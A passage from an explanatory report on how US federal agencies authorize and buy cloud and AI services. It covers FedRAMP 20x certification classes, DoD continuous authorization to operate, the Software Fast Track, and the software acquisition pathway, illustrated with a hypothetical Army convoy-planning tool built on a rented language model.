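Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, earned the first Class C certification under the full rules about two months after the pipeline opened. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the certification lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use the product. By then, seven services held Class A certifications, and nearly 100 more, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process. Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B certification from the pilots, and OpenAI's ChatGPT held a Class C certification from them.

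Class D is not yet open under 20x. FedRAMP intends it for work in which a breach or outage could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life, and expects few commercial companies to make the necessary investment. In July 2026 it planned to pilot Class D late that year and open it in early 2027. On November 16 it delayed the pilot to January 2027, and this phase of 20x will now last until at least June 2027, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026). FedRAMP promised new dates by mid-December.

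Providers can still seek Class D through Rev5 with a sponsoring agency, but only until June 11, 2027. A company that starts now might miss that deadline and have to wait for the 20x version to open. FedRAMP advises providers that are early in the process to get Class C under 20x and add Class D later. It suggests that agencies consider sponsoring a Class D service under Rev5 only if the provider is close to its final assessment. Until Class D opens under 20x, an agency with data that requires it will usually do better to rent a model from a cloud that already has the approval.

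The Class D proposals could also affect how companies build AI products. FedRAMP wants providers to track foreign ownership and influence and, as far as possible, to send federal customer data only to certified outside services. If a chat product forwards questions to another company's model or search engine, the provider would need to check whether that company is certified.

### The priority track for AI chat services

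In August 2025, after a request from the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together the technology heads of federal agencies, FedRAMP began to move certain AI services to the front of the queue. The track covers conversational AI meant for routine use by federal workers, and FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for it:

- The service has the account and access controls that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, permissions by role, and usage analytics.
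- The provider keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want the service, or the CIO Council has recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of government contracts.
- The provider can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

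The first two criteria are partly about security, while the next two measure demand and ease of purchase. FedRAMP helped accepted providers before they submitted their packages, let them submit at any time, and gave them more help afterward to encourage agencies to adopt their products.

GSA said that the 20x pilot had shortened authorization from months to a few weeks, and that focusing on speed would delay FedRAMP's other projects. FedRAMP planned to act as the independent assessor for the first three AI services, which it had never done before. The providers would not have to hire an assessor, but the same office would help an applicant prepare, assess the evidence and grant the approval.

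### OpenAI's path to Moderate

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first product on FedRAMP's priority list on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November, in line with the two-month criterion. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 13, and FedRAMP could not meet with providers during that time. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected three AI services to complete Low authorization in January 2026.

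OpenAI announced on April 27, 2026, that it had reached Moderate, one level higher than it had originally planned, for both ChatGPT Enterprise and the interface that lets programmers build on its models. That was 237 days after FedRAMP had listed the product. The shutdown accounts for at most 43 of those days. The rest are hard to attribute to specific causes, because Moderate requires more evidence than Low and FedRAMP was still testing the requirements while OpenAI was trying to meet them. OpenAI (2026) describes the work as implementing the indicators, collecting evidence and going through review cycles, but gives no durations. The announcement does not mention a Low approval, so the case does not show how long the review planned for November would have taken.

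The case is therefore poor evidence that authorization takes a "few weeks", although it was faster than the 18 months Ignyte estimates for the old route. OpenAI also did not have to find a sponsoring agency. Agencies can read the evidence in OpenAI's online portal when they decide on their own ATOs.

In November 2026 ChatGPT still held a pilot certification. FedRAMP had removed the 12-month limit on pilot certifications in July, and now requires holders to show progress toward meeting the full rules. OpenAI adds features to the certified service by notifying FedRAMP and its own customers, under rules that also affect how it changes models.

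### Where first applications go wrong

A badly drawn boundary is especially likely in AI products because a single question can pass through many components. The text may go to the model, a search tool, a safety filter and a logging service, each perhaps run by a different company. If the provider's diagram shows only the application and the model, federal data may be leaving through a component that nobody assessed. The mistake becomes visible when the automatic inventory, one of the 20x indicators, lists systems missing from the diagram. Since November 2026 the Marketplace has also listed the outside services inside each product's boundary and marked which ones FedRAMP has certified. If the boundary is too wide, reviewers ask for evidence on office systems that never touch federal data.

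Undocumented inheritance occurs when a provider relies on its cloud for a safeguard without explaining which part the cloud performs. The cloud may encrypt stored files, while the customer has to choose who holds the keys. Without a written record, each side can assume that the other has done it. A reviewer who sees an answer such as "the cloud handles this" has to ask for detail and wait. In its rules for Class A, FedRAMP warns providers that merely pointing to their SOC 2 report is "not particularly helpful". In the Moderate pilot, clearly explaining what each piece of evidence was for made reviews significantly faster.

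Assessors struggled in the 20x pilots even with ordinary cloud software. Those in the Moderate pilot did not know how deeply to test, and FedRAMP concluded after the Low pilot that the old control-by-control audit would have to change entirely. An assessor who is also new to language models may check the login page and firewall carefully but never ask who can read stored conversations, whether the developer trains on them, or what the model can reach when it uses other tools. The package then looks complete until an agency's reviewer asks one of those questions. An agency can save time by requesting the assessor's previous AI work at the start and asking those questions itself.

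### Criticism of 20x

The main worry about 20x is that providers supply most of the evidence about themselves. Crowell & Moring note that under the new rules providers largely define and justify their own security methods, which FedRAMP used to prescribe. A provider also writes the programs that check its service, and a badly written check can pass every night without testing anything. FedRAMP replies that an independent assessor must examine the running service, and that the provider remains accountable for the accuracy of everything in the package. In the Moderate pilot, some assessors reviewed the code of the checks, and FedRAMP found that this also made its own reviews faster. Reviewing the code is probably the best protection against a check that tests nothing, although the provider still hires the assessor.

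Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit."*, reported that FedRAMP had approved a large Microsoft cloud product even though the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. Federal reviewers had complained in 2024, before 20x existed, about a lack of detailed security documentation. Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the NSA, called the result "security theater". The case suggests that the old route's long, document-based review can also end in approval without the evidence it was meant to collect. Automated checks might not have uncovered the weakness either, since the provider would have had to write a check for it.

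FedRAMP's small size is the other concern. Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, and it had 28 employees left after losing about 50, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). It finished only 13 of the 26 reviews in the Low pilot before the pilot ended, which it blamed on unexpected demand and the shutdown.

Part of the program's reply is that it completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog, though the number of approvals doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were. It also gained five early-career technologists through a government fellowship (FedRAMP, 2025), and its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) announced openings for senior and mid-level cloud security engineers. The nearly 100 products that had started 20x by November will be a harder test than the pilots. Each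 agency that adopts a certified product also needs someone to review it, and FedRAMP has revised its plans for the coming phase to give agencies more help with those reviews.

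## Continuous authorization in the Defense Department

FedRAMP 20x relies on repeated automated checks to certify commercial cloud services. The Defense Department has been trying a similar approach, called continuous authorization to operate (cATO), with software that it builds and runs itself. A conventional ATO lasts up to three years, unless a significant change reopens it sooner. A cATO has no expiry date, and the team may release new versions as often as it likes while it keeps meeting a set of conditions.

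Supporters argue that a conventional approval soon stops matching the system it describes. Aaron Bishop, the department's chief information security officer, complained that "six months later, the document's outdated and wrong", according to GovConWire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026). Waiting for approval also delays repairs. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the approval process from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while fixes for known faults waited for an ATO. The study gives no details of the case, so the claim is hard to assess.

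### The three conditions

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a February memo to senior Pentagon leaders, set the terms for continuous authorization. In it, the department acknowledged that it had focused on getting systems authorized and had fallen short on monitoring them afterward. A system must meet three conditions to earn a cATO.

Under continuous monitoring, data on every security control has to go to a dashboard that the authorizing official can consult. Automated checks should run as close to real time as feasible. The monitoring plan also has to include the checks that staff do by hand on a slower schedule.

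Active cyber defense requires the system's team to show that it can deploy countermeasures against an attack in real or near real time. Scanning for vulnerabilities and installing patches is not enough. The authorizing official also has to stay in constant contact with the military's cyber units.

To secure its software supply chain, the team must build its software on an approved platform that follows one of the department's reference designs. The platform also produces a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the software's components, including those that others wrote.

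An authorizing official who thinks a system qualifies for a cATO takes the case to the chief information security officer of their service or agency. The two then present it to the department's chief information security officer, who decides. The official who signs the ATO therefore cannot grant a cATO. The ATO stays in force, and the cATO changes only the requirements for renewing it.

The department examines how a team produces software, not each release. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* divide the assessment into platform, process and people. (DevSecOps is the practice of having developers, security staff and operators work together with shared automated tools.) Applicants need a current ATO with no finding rated "High" or "Very High". They must demonstrate the automated checkpoints in their pipeline, or at least supply screenshots,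 and explain what they do with the SBOMs when someone discovers a new vulnerability. A qualified outside party must conduct a penetration test of both the development and operational environments within 90 days, and again every year. The team must also show that all members, whatever their rank, have gone through the process for joining and leaving.

The department's chief information security officer can revoke a cATO if monitoring or an outside assessment reveals poor security, or if poor practice causes an incident. The officer can also revoke it if the department's tolerance for risk changes, even if the team has done nothing wrong. The system can return to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official approves. Users may not notice the change, but the team can no longer release new versions under the cATO.

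### One release through the pipeline

Suppose a military service runs the chatbot that summarizes uploaded documents, and its authorizing official has accepted for now that the application does not delete old uploads on schedule. The department gives teams considerable freedom in choosing their tools, but a typical release would begin with a developer writing the fix and a colleague reviewing it, because nobody should be able to approve their own code.

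The pipeline, a chain of automated tools, builds the application and tests whether it still works. One tool checks the source code for common mistakes. Another lists every outside library in the build, which becomes the SBOM, and compares the list with a public register of known vulnerabilities. Each stage ends at a control gate, which blocks the build if a result falls outside a threshold that the authorizing official has approved. For example, if the threshold rules out critical vulnerabilities and the scan finds one in the library that opens PDF files, the gate blocks the build. The developer then substitutes a repaired version of the library and the pipeline starts again, without the team having to ask the authorizing official for anything.

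The application passes every gate on the second run. Another tool attacks a running copy and finds no vulnerabilities. The pipeline cryptographically signs the finished package so that the production environment can reject it if anyone alters it afterward. The pipeline then deploys the package.

The new version sends telemetry (records of logins, errors, network connections and settings changes) to the dashboard. Three weeks later, a researcher publishes a flaw in a library that had no known flaws on release day. The platform searches its stored SBOMs and finds that the chatbot is affected. Before the team has finished the patch, one copy of the chatbot begins to contact an unfamiliar address. The platform shuts that copy down, starts a clean one and alerts the service's cyber defenders, who investigate with the team. The patch goes through the same pipeline that afternoon. If the event exceeded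 the agreed thresholds, the defenders or the security assessor could also open a review of the cATO.

Officials must have approved the shutdown response in advance. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), the policy under which Army systems move to a cATO, requires automated responses of this kind, along with alerts and dashboards.

The thresholds determine how much protection all this provides, and attackers may be making them harder to set. Bishop warned that AI tools tend to chain vulnerabilities together to attack faster. A gate that checks each flaw separately would let through minor flaws that are dangerous in combination.

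### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that would extend this way of working beyond the teams that had earned a cATO. The department promised "real-time cyber defense at operational speed". Its one-page chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches the construct's five phases to the steps of the Risk Management Framework (RMF).

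| Phase | What happens | RMF steps |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The team forms, with cyber defenders already on it, and selects security requirements | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Engineers implement the requirements and begin sending monitoring data | Implement |
| Test | Analysts review automated test reports, high-risk systems undergo penetration tests, and the team fixes what they find | Assess |
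| Onboard | Cyber defenders check the critical controls and connect the system fully, or partly and in isolation | Authorize |
| Operations | Dashboards and alerts track risk, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect the system | Monitor |

The construct also has ten tenets. Four come from earlier policy. Inheritance from shared services and reciprocity were already part of the RMF, and continuous monitoring and DevSecOps were central to the 2022 memo. The other six are automation, staff training, security assessments, critical controls, cyber survivability (which includes strong encryption and incident response plans) and "operationalization", the department's word for building threat detection and incident response into daily work.

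Critical controls could affect the speed of approvals the most. According to Carroll, NIST's catalog contains more than 1,000 controls, but authorizing officials care about a subset that they rarely write down, so applicants have to guess which ones matter. A short, common list would remove much of the guesswork. The Department of Defense's *Strategic Tenets* tell staff to follow the critical controls but do not list any, and Carroll recommends publishing them.

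The watch officer can also disconnect a system, which stops it from serving its users, whereas a system that loses its cATO can keep running under its old ATO. Carroll describes a related dispute over security operations centers, the teams that watch for attacks. These teams sometimes ask for administrator access to applications they do not fully understand, and could accidentally cause an outage.

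### Software Fast Track

The cATO helps teams that already have an ATO and an approved platform, while Software Fast Track (SWFT) is for commercial software that vendors have built elsewhere. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, established SWFT in an April 24, 2025 memo. According to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), her office had 90 days to develop a framework and an implementation plan covering security requirements, software verification, secure information sharing, and risk decisions led by the federal government.

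Arrington described the planned procedure in speeches. The department would assess vendors on 12 risk characteristics, ranging from finances to cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. A vendor would supply SBOMs for its test ("sandbox") and production environments, plus one from a third party. Reviewers could compare the third party's SBOM with the vendor's own to find libraries the vendor missed or left out. Breaking Defense reported that a third party would also assess the vendor's cybersecurity.

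The vendor would upload everything to the department's compliance database, where AI tools would analyze it. If the package met the requirements for a "digital ATO", Arrington said, "we won't have to wait on a human to review it", according to MeriTalk. This is hard to reconcile with her own memo, which called for government-led risk decisions. George Lamb, another department official, went further and spoke of "outsourcing the authority", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. Carroll points out that outside firms may assess risks but not accept them. A fast track can therefore greatly shorten the preparation for a decision, but a federal official still has to sign.

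The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, released in December 2025, analyzes 420 responses to the department's request for industry comments. Ninety percent of the companies said they would provide an SBOM, but some of them meant SBOMs for other companies' software. About 61 percent of all respondents clearly offered one for their own. Ninety-eight percent offered the kind of material that goes into a security assessment report, such as vulnerability scans, but only 22 percent offered a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses they have not yet fixed. Authorizing officials need that list more than almost anything else in the package to decide which risks to accept.

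### What is in force and what is still a plan

Arrington told reporters in 2025 that she was "blowing up the RMF", and Breaking Defense reported that continuous ATOs would probably replace the standard kind. A Pentagon spokesperson was more cautious, telling DefenseScoop (2025) that the RMF would remain "a structured process" with more automation and monitoring, and that SWFT was separate from the effort to reform it. The cautious account has proved more accurate so far. The department, now called the Department of War, still lists both the RMF instruction and the 2022 cATO memo in the policy library on its website.

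In 2026 the new chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference in Baltimore that her office was "already moving out on" an overhaul of the RMF and the ATO process that builds on the construct, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Bishop, speaking before mid-June, expected the reform to arrive over the following months. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Davies signed an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on September 8. Vance (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, describes it as a department-wide policy for developing, buying and managing such software. On October 23 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to speed up accreditation for vendors, according to Mitchell (2026) in *As Project Gatekeeper goes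 live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*.

| Measure | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cATO memo | February 2022 | In force, alongside the RMF |
| Army cATO policy | December 2024 | In force for Army systems |
| Software Fast Track | April 2025 | Memo signed; framework promised for July 2025; the December 2025 summary is not an implementation plan |
| Risk Management Construct | September 2025 | Announced; officials still described the overhaul of the RMF as under way in 2026 |
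| Section 1521 of the defense authorization act | Fiscal year 2026 | Law; requires deadlines for ATO decisions |
| Accelerated Mission Software instruction | September 2026 | In force |
| Project Gatekeeper | October 2026 | Live for the Army; frontier AI models to join its security testing "soon" |

Section 1521 differs from the other measures because Congress imposed it and it puts pressure on the people who cause delays. According to Carroll, it requires the department to set timelines for ATO decisions, provide procedures for appealing and escalating stalled approvals, and justify delays in writing. Carroll calls it the only reform that directly changes who is accountable for delays, but doubts whether the department will apply it rigorously enough to change behavior.

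### The missing measurements

There appears to be no official public count of systems with a cATO. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on how long ATOs take and found none, for the whole process or for any stage. Without a baseline, nobody can calculate how much time the cATO has saved.

The available figures are partial. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that authorization took up to 36 months and that more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. One program encountered an authorizing official with a backlog of more than a year. These delays occurred in the ordinary process, mostly before anyone had tested the software, so a cATO would not have prevented them.

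Officials also quote very short times, such as an "ATO in a day". Carroll found that nearly all such claims concern programs that had already built an automated pipeline and a relationship with an authorizing official. The claims are therefore plausible but unrepresentative, and they leave out preparation time. A team that can release an update in a day may have spent two years preparing.

Audits contain little information about the cATO. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that three of five weapons programs it reviewed had left cybersecurity process requirements out of their contracts when they were awarded. Contractors who had to "comply with the RMF" could not tell what the government wanted. This problem arises before the first ATO and would slow a team seeking a cATO. Teams with a cATO undergo a penetration test every year, but the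 results go to the authorizing official. Section 1521 requires reports to Congress on ATO decisions, denials and workforce qualifications. These reports may provide the first consistent figures.

### Objections and replies

Some of the reform looks like relabeling. Efforts to replace one-time approvals with continuous monitoring began around 2013, and the government formally required such monitoring in 2014. More than a decade later, Carroll calls it one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework, with officials still issuing ATOs for one to three years and returning to a system only when the ATO expires. The construct's phases cover the same seven steps as before. The cATO did make a specific change, though, because a team that holds one no longer needs a new authorization for every update. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*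 quotes Arrington describing the construct as a "cultural shift". The number of systems that authorizing officials monitor between approvals would show whether the culture has shifted, but the department has not yet reported it.

Adoption is also uneven. In 2022 Jason Weiss, then the department's chief software officer, said that the services had been using the term "continuous ATO" in different ways, according to Federal News Network. The memo was supposed to end the confusion, but it left the final decision to the department's chief information security officer, while the Army's 2024 policy reserves it for the Army's own chief information officer. The Army's policy puts the decision closer to the systems, at the risk that other services will not recognize its cATOs. Davies and Bishop say the overhaul will make reciprocity fundamental. "You do it once for the Department of War," Bishop told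 contractors, and "you are good to go". Older programs have a harder time because some still run on 1990s code that does not fit a modern pipeline. Carroll expects cATOs to work best for applications that already run in the cloud on shared services, and less well for drones and other equipment in the field.

Vendors' main complaint about SWFT was that they did not know what counts as an attestation, a formal statement that they follow secure development practices. Three-quarters of the responses referred to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, the standard SWFT might use, but it describes good practice without prescribing specific controls. Companies could not tell whether they could attest for themselves or would need an outside assessor, what evidence to keep, or how often to renew the statement. Some warned that the cost could drive small businesses out of selling to the department.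 The department's summary recorded these concerns and the call for a clear definition but did not supply one. GovCIO Media & Research also identified a shortage of independent assessors with the clearances to examine classified software, so requiring outside assessment could create a new queue.

Carroll would go further than the department and drop much of the checklist. Once a system meets the critical controls, AI agents would attack it continuously to find weaknesses, and officials would rank repairs by how much each weakness endangers the mission. The Army's plan to add frontier models to Project Gatekeeper's testing is a small step in that direction. Carroll acknowledges that reviewers may trust the tools too readily and that a central record of weaknesses would attract attackers. But she argues that today's assessors already fill in checklists for technology they do not understand.

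### The British alternative

The UK Ministry of Defence has been replacing accreditation since 2023 with an approach called Secure by Design. Previously, an accreditor reviewed a system and approved it for use. Now the senior official responsible for a program and the team that delivers it are accountable for its cyber risk, and must keep managing it from the first plans until the system leaves service.

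The two countries give the decision to different people. The Pentagon keeps the ATO and adds a second, more senior official who can grant or revoke the cATO. It separates security from purchasing so that cost and schedule do not override security. According to Carroll, the disadvantage is that delays do not hurt authorizing officials, so it is always safer for them to ask for another document. The British approach makes the same person responsible for delivering a system and for its security, which should reduce unnecessary delay. But a program head who is behind schedule has a reason to judge a risk acceptable and does not need an accreditor's agreement. Which approach is better depends on whether a late delivery or an overly optimistic judgment of risk would be worse for the system concerned.

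### What carries over to a model service

Most of a chatbot fits easily within a cATO. The web page, the database and the programs that load the model are ordinary software, so the team can scan them, list their components, sign them and monitor them in use. The department can fix a flaw in an update to the serving software as quickly as any other software flaw.

The model's weights are different because the department does not run the pipeline that produces them. The cATO is a judgment about a platform, a process and a team that officials have inspected, but a commercial developer trains its model in its own facilities with its own staff. The closest case in the department's criteria is a software factory that delivers to another environment with its own ATO, such as a ship. The two sides need agreements for delivering the software and sending results back. But that factory also has an ATO,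 which an AI company's training process normally lacks.

The usual evidence is also less informative. An SBOM, a list of software components, can identify the weights file and its version but not what the model learned from its training data. Tools that search source code for mistakes can't find them in a weights file, which consists of numbers. In Carroll's hypothetical AI drone program, an assessor asks for documents that are meaningless for a model or impossible to produce, and the two sides spend weeks working out substitutes.

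A handful of companies, including AI firms, told the department that NIST's development framework was not written for products like theirs. The department answered that this "could only be a perception", since the companies had offered little detail. The department was right to ask for specifics, and the framework suits the code around a model. But the companies also have a point, because ordinary software development has no close equivalent to training.

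Some of the cATO's methods still work if the team adapts them. A contract with the developer can require test results, a channel for reporting faults and advance notice of new versions. If the department holds the weights, it can keep the old version and restore it within minutes, but if it rents the model, it depends on the provider to keep the old version available. The team can also add its own control gate, which runs a fixed set of documents through each new model and blocks the model if the summaries get worse.

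Without such a gate, a new model version could reach users the same day on its security results alone. Telemetry would show slow responses or unusual connections, but not whether the summaries had gotten worse. Bishop told the contractors that a tool that is 80 percent right is not good enough to put in a soldier's hands. A cATO dashboard will not show a tool's accuracy unless the team builds a test to measure it.

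## Buying and fielding models through the software acquisition pathway

A cATO speeds up releases only for a team that already has requirements, money and a contract. The software acquisition pathway, the Defense Department's procurement route for frequently released software, shortens the work of getting those but does not remove the need for an ATO.

### Why software has its own route

The department wrote its older buying rules for ships, aircraft and other hardware. Officials fixed the requirements early and reviewed progress at a few large milestones. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the costliest weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. On such a schedule, users first see the software when it has become expensive to change.

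*Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn and Smith, 2026), a symposium paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, traces the software acquisition pathway to a 2019 Defense Innovation Board study and to pilot programs that tested the new rules. Congress required such a pathway in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), or Instruction 5000.87, sets out how it works. The instruction exempted programs from the joint process the services used to validate their requirements, and from the rules for major defense programs, however much the software costs.

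The pathway has one version for applications, which run on commercial hardware or in the cloud, and another for software embedded in weapons and vehicles. A planning tool that uses a rented language model would normally follow the applications version.

### From planning to yearly releases

In the planning phase, the organization that will use the software drafts a capability needs statement, a short, high-level description of what the software should improve. The organization's sponsor, the official who represents the users and secures resources, approves the statement. A program that the Joint Staff considers important to several services must write a Software Initial Capabilities Document instead, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*.

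The sponsor and the program manager also sign a user agreement, which commits users' time to the project and settles who decides on priorities, features and readiness for deployment. The program then needs an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. A decision authority, usually the service's acquisition executive or a delegate, checks all five documents before the execution phase can begin.

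In the execution phase, the team first builds a minimum viable product, an early version that users try and criticize. It then builds the minimum viable capability release, the first version good enough for real operations, unless the early version already qualifies. For applications, this release must reach an operational environment within one year of the program first committing funds, including time for operational testing.

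After that, the team must deliver new capabilities at least once a year and can issue security fixes at any time. It chooses the contents of each release from a backlog, a ranked list of user needs, defects and suppliers' updates. At least once a year, the sponsor and users also carry out a value assessment to judge whether the improvements were timely and worth the money. The program's leaders use the result when they decide what to fund next.

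### The order of March 6, 2025

Few programs used the pathway at first. Four years after it opened, the Pentagon was assembling software experts to help program offices adopt it, according to Federal News Network's *DoD stands up ‘SWAT team’ to help speed software acquisition*. The Consulting Report's *DoD Establishes Software Expert Team to Boost Acquisition Pathway Adoption* reported that about 50 programs were using the pathway.

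Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon systems. His order, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), also requires programs still in the planning phase to use two faster contracting methods by default wherever the law allows. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, the Defense Department describes a problem and companies propose commercial solutions. An Other Transaction is an agreement that is generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Hegseth barred the services from adding their own restrictions on using these methods.

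These methods help small companies most. Startups that could not meet the requirements for bidding on government contracts typically worked as subcontractors to large defense firms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge*. The department can now deal with such startups directly. The disadvantage is less public information, since GAO has found that Other Transactions risk reducing accountability and transparency.

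The change unsettled contracting staff. Steven Morani, then the acting head of weapons buying, acknowledged "a lot of angst up front" in GovExec's *SecDef’s software memo causing ‘angst,' defense official says* (2025), and saw it as a sign that the culture had to change. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025), acquisition executives should ask programs that don't use the pathway to justify that choice. An existing program can transfer with an updated strategy, a transition plan and a signed memorandum, and should keep delivering software during the move.

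### Where the pathway meets the ATO

The order does not mention authorization. A program on the pathway therefore answers to two officials, and approval from one does not bind the other. The decision authority judges whether the program has a sound plan and deserves more money, while the authorizing official judges whether the software is safe enough to run.

Instruction 5000.87 requires programs to coordinate with the authorizing official and automate security tests and monitoring so that they can support a cATO or a faster accreditation. Its glossary optimistically describes an ATO as "nearly guaranteed" for finished software if the team has built security in from the start. The 2022 memo on continuous authorization later set much stricter conditions.

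Without a cATO, the authorizing official has to approve any release that changes the system significantly, and time spent waiting for approval counts toward the one-year limit for the first release. The slowest projects in a survey that Carroll cites needed up to 36 months for authorization, three times that limit. A program manager who contacts the authorizing official only after the software is finished can miss the limit even if every contract was quick.

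### One case with dates

Suppose an Army logistics command has custom software for planning supply convoys. Units send in requests as free text, and the command wants a language model to read them and draft a plan for a human planner to correct. The requests contain CUI, so the model needs approval at IL4 or higher. The command rents GPT-5.4 through Amazon's GovCloud. The table uses invented dates for the program and real dates for the model.

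| Date | Program | Models |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | The decision authority signs the memorandum, and planning begins | |
| March 5 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 |
| April 20 | The decision authority approves the five documents, and execution begins | |
| May 4 | The program commits its first funds | |
| June 3 | Developers start building with made-up requests | Amazon offers GPT-5.4 in GovCloud |
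| June 25 | | GPT-5.4 has IL4 and IL5 approval on Amazon's cloud |
| July 20 | Twelve planners try the minimum viable product | |
| August 24 | The program manager adds GPT-5.6 Terra to the backlog | Amazon offers GPT-5.6 Terra in GovCloud |
| October 5 | The team sends its package to the authorizing official | |
| November 9 | The authorizing official approves the change to the tool's ATO | |
| November 16 | The first usable release reaches planners | |

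Planning is quick because the convoy software already has a requirements document. The Defense Acquisition University allows a program to enter execution with an existing document if that document is still current. The command hires a small company through a Commercial Solutions Opening to connect the model to the tool. The command rents the model itself under the Army's existing cloud agreement, since the department prefers shared services to new ones. The program manager still has to check the model's license against the program's intellectual property plan.

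In July the planners discover that the model sometimes routes heavy trucks over weak bridges. Nobody on the team can repair the model, so the developers write a check that compares every draft route with the Army's bridge data. The check is ordinary custom software, which the pathway handles well. Users find the fault early, the team puts it at the top of the backlog, and the check goes into the first release.

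GPT-5.6 Terra becomes available in GovCloud five weeks later. The people named in the user agreement decide to stay with GPT-5.4 because switching would mean repeating the planners' trial, and Amazon's notice doesn't mention approval for CUI.

The release comes 196 days after the first funds, well inside the one-year limit, when GPT-5.4 is 256 days old. If the program had used the full year, the model would have been 14 months old when operations began. If the program had then waited another full year to change it, planners would have been using a 26-month-old model, and the program would still have met every deadline.

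### How well the guidance covers AI

Purdue University researchers Lugo and Davis (2026) tested the pathway's guidance on two hypothetical programs in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, published in June. One program uses AI to recommend targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, with a human making the final decision. The other is a conventional flight planner that computes fuel-efficient routes. They took both through the planning phase and assessed whether the instruction and its related policies gave a program office enough direction to act on five subjects, rating the coverage of each as explicit, partial or absent.

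| Subject | Coverage for the targeting program | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum rules on the origin, labeling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice sits in separate guidance that an office may overlook |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, model weights and settings |
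| Upkeep after release | Partial | No thresholds for declining accuracy, retraining or reauthorization |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review point |

The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five subjects. This suggests that the gaps come from AI and not from loose drafting that would cause problems for any software program. The good result on testing depends on extra guidance from the Pentagon's chief AI office. An office that reads only the core instruction might write tests that expect the same answer every time.

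Lugo and Davis recommend a third version of the pathway, for AI. Programs on it would have to describe their datasets, define what triggers retraining, rollback or reauthorization, and plan for human oversight. Each office would no longer have to assemble the rules from many documents, but the new version would add paperwork to a pathway that the department created to reduce it. O'Hearn and Smith think the current process can work for AI if programs add some activities and change others.

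The study's one researcher with defense acquisition experience did all the coding, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have reached the same ratings. The study also did not follow a real program or examine the execution phase, when models are updated. The researchers caution that their results may apply less to simpler services such as GenAI.mil. For the convoy tool, some of the gaps are also someone else's responsibility. The command does not train GPT-5.4, so it doesn't need rules on labeling training data, but it does need a threshold for declining accuracy and a record of which model version produced each plan.

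### How programs use the pathway

O'Hearn and Smith list five problems that their institute has seen while helping programs adopt the pathway. Teams start before they understand modern software development. They paste an old, detailed requirements document into the template for the needs statement, which removes the flexibility the template was meant to provide. Their user agreements involve people too far from the daily work. They learn of delays from their metrics too late to act. They also disagree with testers and users about what the first release should contain. The institute offers guides for each problem, though some were unfinished when the paper appeared. The list is based on advisers' experience and does not include how often each problem occurs.

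Few large weapon programs use the software acquisition pathway. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* found that three of the programs it reviewed used it in 2026, up from none a year earlier. Two of the three, a satellite ground system called FORGE and a military GPS receiver, moved to the pathway only after their five-year rapid prototyping efforts had expired. Another 48 programs used modern software methods on other acquisition routes. GAO considers the department poorly placed to oversee frequent releases on those routes. Fewer than half of the programs using modern methods reported having a software factory, the shared set of tools these methods depend on. The department has not yet acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations to build these methods into its requirements and oversight rules for every route.

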